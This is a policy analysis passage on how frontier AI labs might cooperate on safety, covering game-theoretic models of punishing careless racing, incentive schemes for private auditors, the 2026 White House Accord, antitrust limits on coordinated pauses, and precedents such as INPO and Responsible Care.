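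Punishing only teams that break a commitment to be careful works better than punishing every careless team when the risk is low, because teams remain free to take risks openly. It also works better in much of the middle range of risk, particularly if punishing a rival slows the punisher down too. At a risk of 60 percent, for example, commitments make careless behaviour rarer for most combinations of how much punishment slows the rival and how much it slows the punisher. At 75 percent and above, careful behaviour dominates under either system, so commitments add little. Some teams promise to be careful and then cheat when punishment slows the rival only a little or the punisher a lot.

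In this model, a disaster harms only the team that took the risk, which is a serious limitation for AI. If a disaster also did damage to outsiders worth ten times the prize, society would want both teams to be careful at any risk above 3 percent, not 33 percent. The system would therefore let teams take risks between 3 and 33 percent that society should stop.

The model also assumes that teams learn by copying what has worked for others. A handful of labs in a single race may not have time to learn this way, and a catastrophe could end the race before they learn.

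### How to pay an inspector

Labs can't be punished for breaking a safety promise unless someone discovers that they broke it. Under one proposal, governments would set safety targets and license private companies to check that AI developers meet them. Every developer would have to hire one of these private regulators. In theory, competition among the regulators would lead them to develop better tests than a single government agency would.

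*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows that whether private regulators inspect AI companies thoroughly depends on how the government pays them. In the paper's main example, a thorough inspection catches a careless company 60 percent of the time and a superficial one never does, but the thorough inspection costs the regulator 1 unit more. The government can pay the regulator a bounty of 1.2 units for each careless company it catches, or a "vigilant incentive" of 1.2 units that the regulator receives unless it misses a careless company.

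| How companies behave | Thorough, with bounty | Superficial, with bounty | Thorough, with vigilant pay | Superficial, with vigilant pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only if inspections are thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always careless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Paying a regulator a bounty for catching violators fails because companies can see how thorough the regulator is before they decide how careful to be. A thorough regulator deters them from breaking the rules, so it collects no bounties and loses money. It then stops looking for violations, and the companies stop being careful. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because the regulator would still earn nothing from a company it has deterred.

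Vigilant pay rewards the regulator for deterring carelessness. But if every company is careful whatever the regulator does, a superficial inspection earns more than a thorough one, and regulators may become complacent. Bova and colleagues compare such regulators to the credit rating agencies that overlooked new risks before the 2008 financial crisis.

Vigilant pay also requires the government to do some inspections itself, because it can't withhold a regulator's pay unless it learns what the regulator missed. If the regulator missed a system that went on to cause a catastrophe, withholding the pay afterward would be too late to prevent the harm.

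### What the labs agreed in 2026

Amodei proposed three steps in his September essay, which the law firm Holland & Knight summarises. First, outside evaluators such as METR would work inside each lab, with access similar to an employee's, and report on incidents and safety practices. Anthropic committed to this step alone, and Altman backed the idea. Second, labs in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits on development. Amodei suggested the limits might apply to training compute, the design of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI. Third, coordination would extend to undemocratic countries, with international inspections.

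Such evaluators would make conditional promises easier to rely on. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside large American banks. But a lab can turn METR away, while a bank has to admit its supervisors, who are public officials.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do, including whether they hack other systems, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. Each also agreed to have an outside auditor or evaluator test the controls and an independent board committee oversee the results.

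The Accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It also names no common auditor and no standard method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and companies don't have to publish what their auditors find. An auditor that a lab can replace has reason not to examine the lab too closely. Gan finds that the Accord would not slow the race in the racing model, because each lab could still choose how much compute to use for capability research and would gain as much as before from speeding up.

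### When an agreement looks like a cartel

An agreement to slow down would address that problem, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some kinds of agreement whatever the justification, including agreements among competitors to limit output. A joint pause could fall into that category, because labs would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

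Felstead doubts that labs could rely on safety as a defence. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978 because the law assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might treat AI differently, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who aren't party to any sale, but a lab could spend years in court before finding out.

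Losing such a case could also be expensive, because private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose Lab A agreed with its rivals to delay a model by six weeks, and its customers proved that the delay had cost them $50 million. Lab A could owe them $150 million, on top of the $120 million in revenue it lost by waiting.

The antitrust risk of a pause depends on how labs arrange it. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a lab pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other labs then pause work on similar models. The risk is low if each lab decides for itself, much higher if the labs sign a formal agreement, and somewhere in between if they sign separate contracts with a shared auditor. But the commitments, verification and penalties that would keep labs from breaking a pause would also help a plaintiff prove that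 they had an agreement.

Holland & Knight suggests that labs would be in a stronger legal position if they funded safety research together but each set its own timetable. Yet in Gan's model, requiring labs to do more safety research leads them to do more capability research too. The agreement that is easiest to defend in court may therefore do little to slow the race.

There is good reason to be suspicious of safety agreements among labs. aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a lab that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model reaches the market. Askell and colleagues explain why safety could still be an exception to the usual objection to agreements between competitors. A price war hurts sellers but gives customers lower prices, so the law rightly protects it. When labs compete by cutting safety, people who aren't their customers may be hurt, and the labs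 themselves may prefer to stop.

### Legal ways to cooperate

Labs can already share some information. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said companies could generally exchange technical details of cyber threats. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for an antitrust waiver. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement doesn't necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or on release dates.

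Labs can ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a specific plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said that any frontier lab with a concern would get a meeting. A favourable answer would reassure the labs about federal enforcement, but their customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

Published guidelines would help more companies at once. The Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them, and the agencies asked for comments on new ones in February 2026. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) asks for safe harbours, kinds of cooperation that companies could pursue without fear of a challenge. An existing law on joint research and standard-setting guarantees that qualifying projects are judged under the rule of reason, but Holland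 & Knight says the law gives labs only partial protection.

Congress could also create an exemption. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed one that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, Bloomberg reported in September that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. As described there, the exemption would not cover agreements to slow AI development.

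Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, had already said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, because he thinks the combination would protect them from new competitors (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*).

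Some of Ferguson's critics agree with him about the exemption. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that labs don't need one because the law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. He is probably right about sharing test results or warnings, but his argument doesn't settle whether labs could legally agree to delay their models, which is the kind of cooperation most likely to look like a cartel.

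Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop at certain levels of capability. Labs that stopped together would then be obeying the law rather than conspiring. But such a law would replace their agreement with a common rule, and he sees no sign that Congress is about to pass one.

### Industry bodies and their record

Labs could also set up an industry body under public supervision. One model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private American organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees the organisation's rules and can overturn its penalties. A similar body for AI could require every frontier lab to join, use their fees to hire expert inspectors, and punish labs that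 broke the rules, while a public agency made sure it didn't serve only its members.

Public supervision can also protect a cartel. Until 1975, members of the New York Stock Exchange fixed the commissions they charged. That year the Supreme Court ruled them immune from antitrust law because the Securities and Exchange Commission had supervised the practice. A self-regulatory body for AI labs would need a supervisor willing to reject rules that mainly kept out competitors.

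American chemical companies launched a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow common environmental and safety codes but faced no penalties for breaking them. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies outside the programme. Companies chose whether to join, so the programme may not have caused the difference, but the study gives no evidence that promises alone made members cleaner.

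Nuclear operators have a better record. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year to inspect plants and spread good practices among them. Askell and colleagues say people generally consider INPO more successful than Responsible Care, perhaps because it has an agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose real penalties.

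The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why those penalties matter. INPO had repeatedly criticised how it was run, but the plant's managers failed to fix the problems. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the company's board to act, and the top executives left.

Frontier labs resemble nuclear operators in some ways. There are few of them, and Anthropic has told investors that an accident at one lab could damage them all. But most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions when they founded INPO, so they lost little by helping one another. A lab that shares its methods may be helping a direct competitor.

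The Accord has no penalties and no regulator behind it, so it is closer to Responsible Care than to INPO. Lab B would gain about $71 billion by breaking its agreement with Lab C, and an industry body would struggle to impose a fine that large. But if a public agency could keep Lab B's system off the market, the lab would risk losing its chance at the $400 billion prize. Cheating would no longer be profitable once the lab expected to be caught about a quarter of the time.
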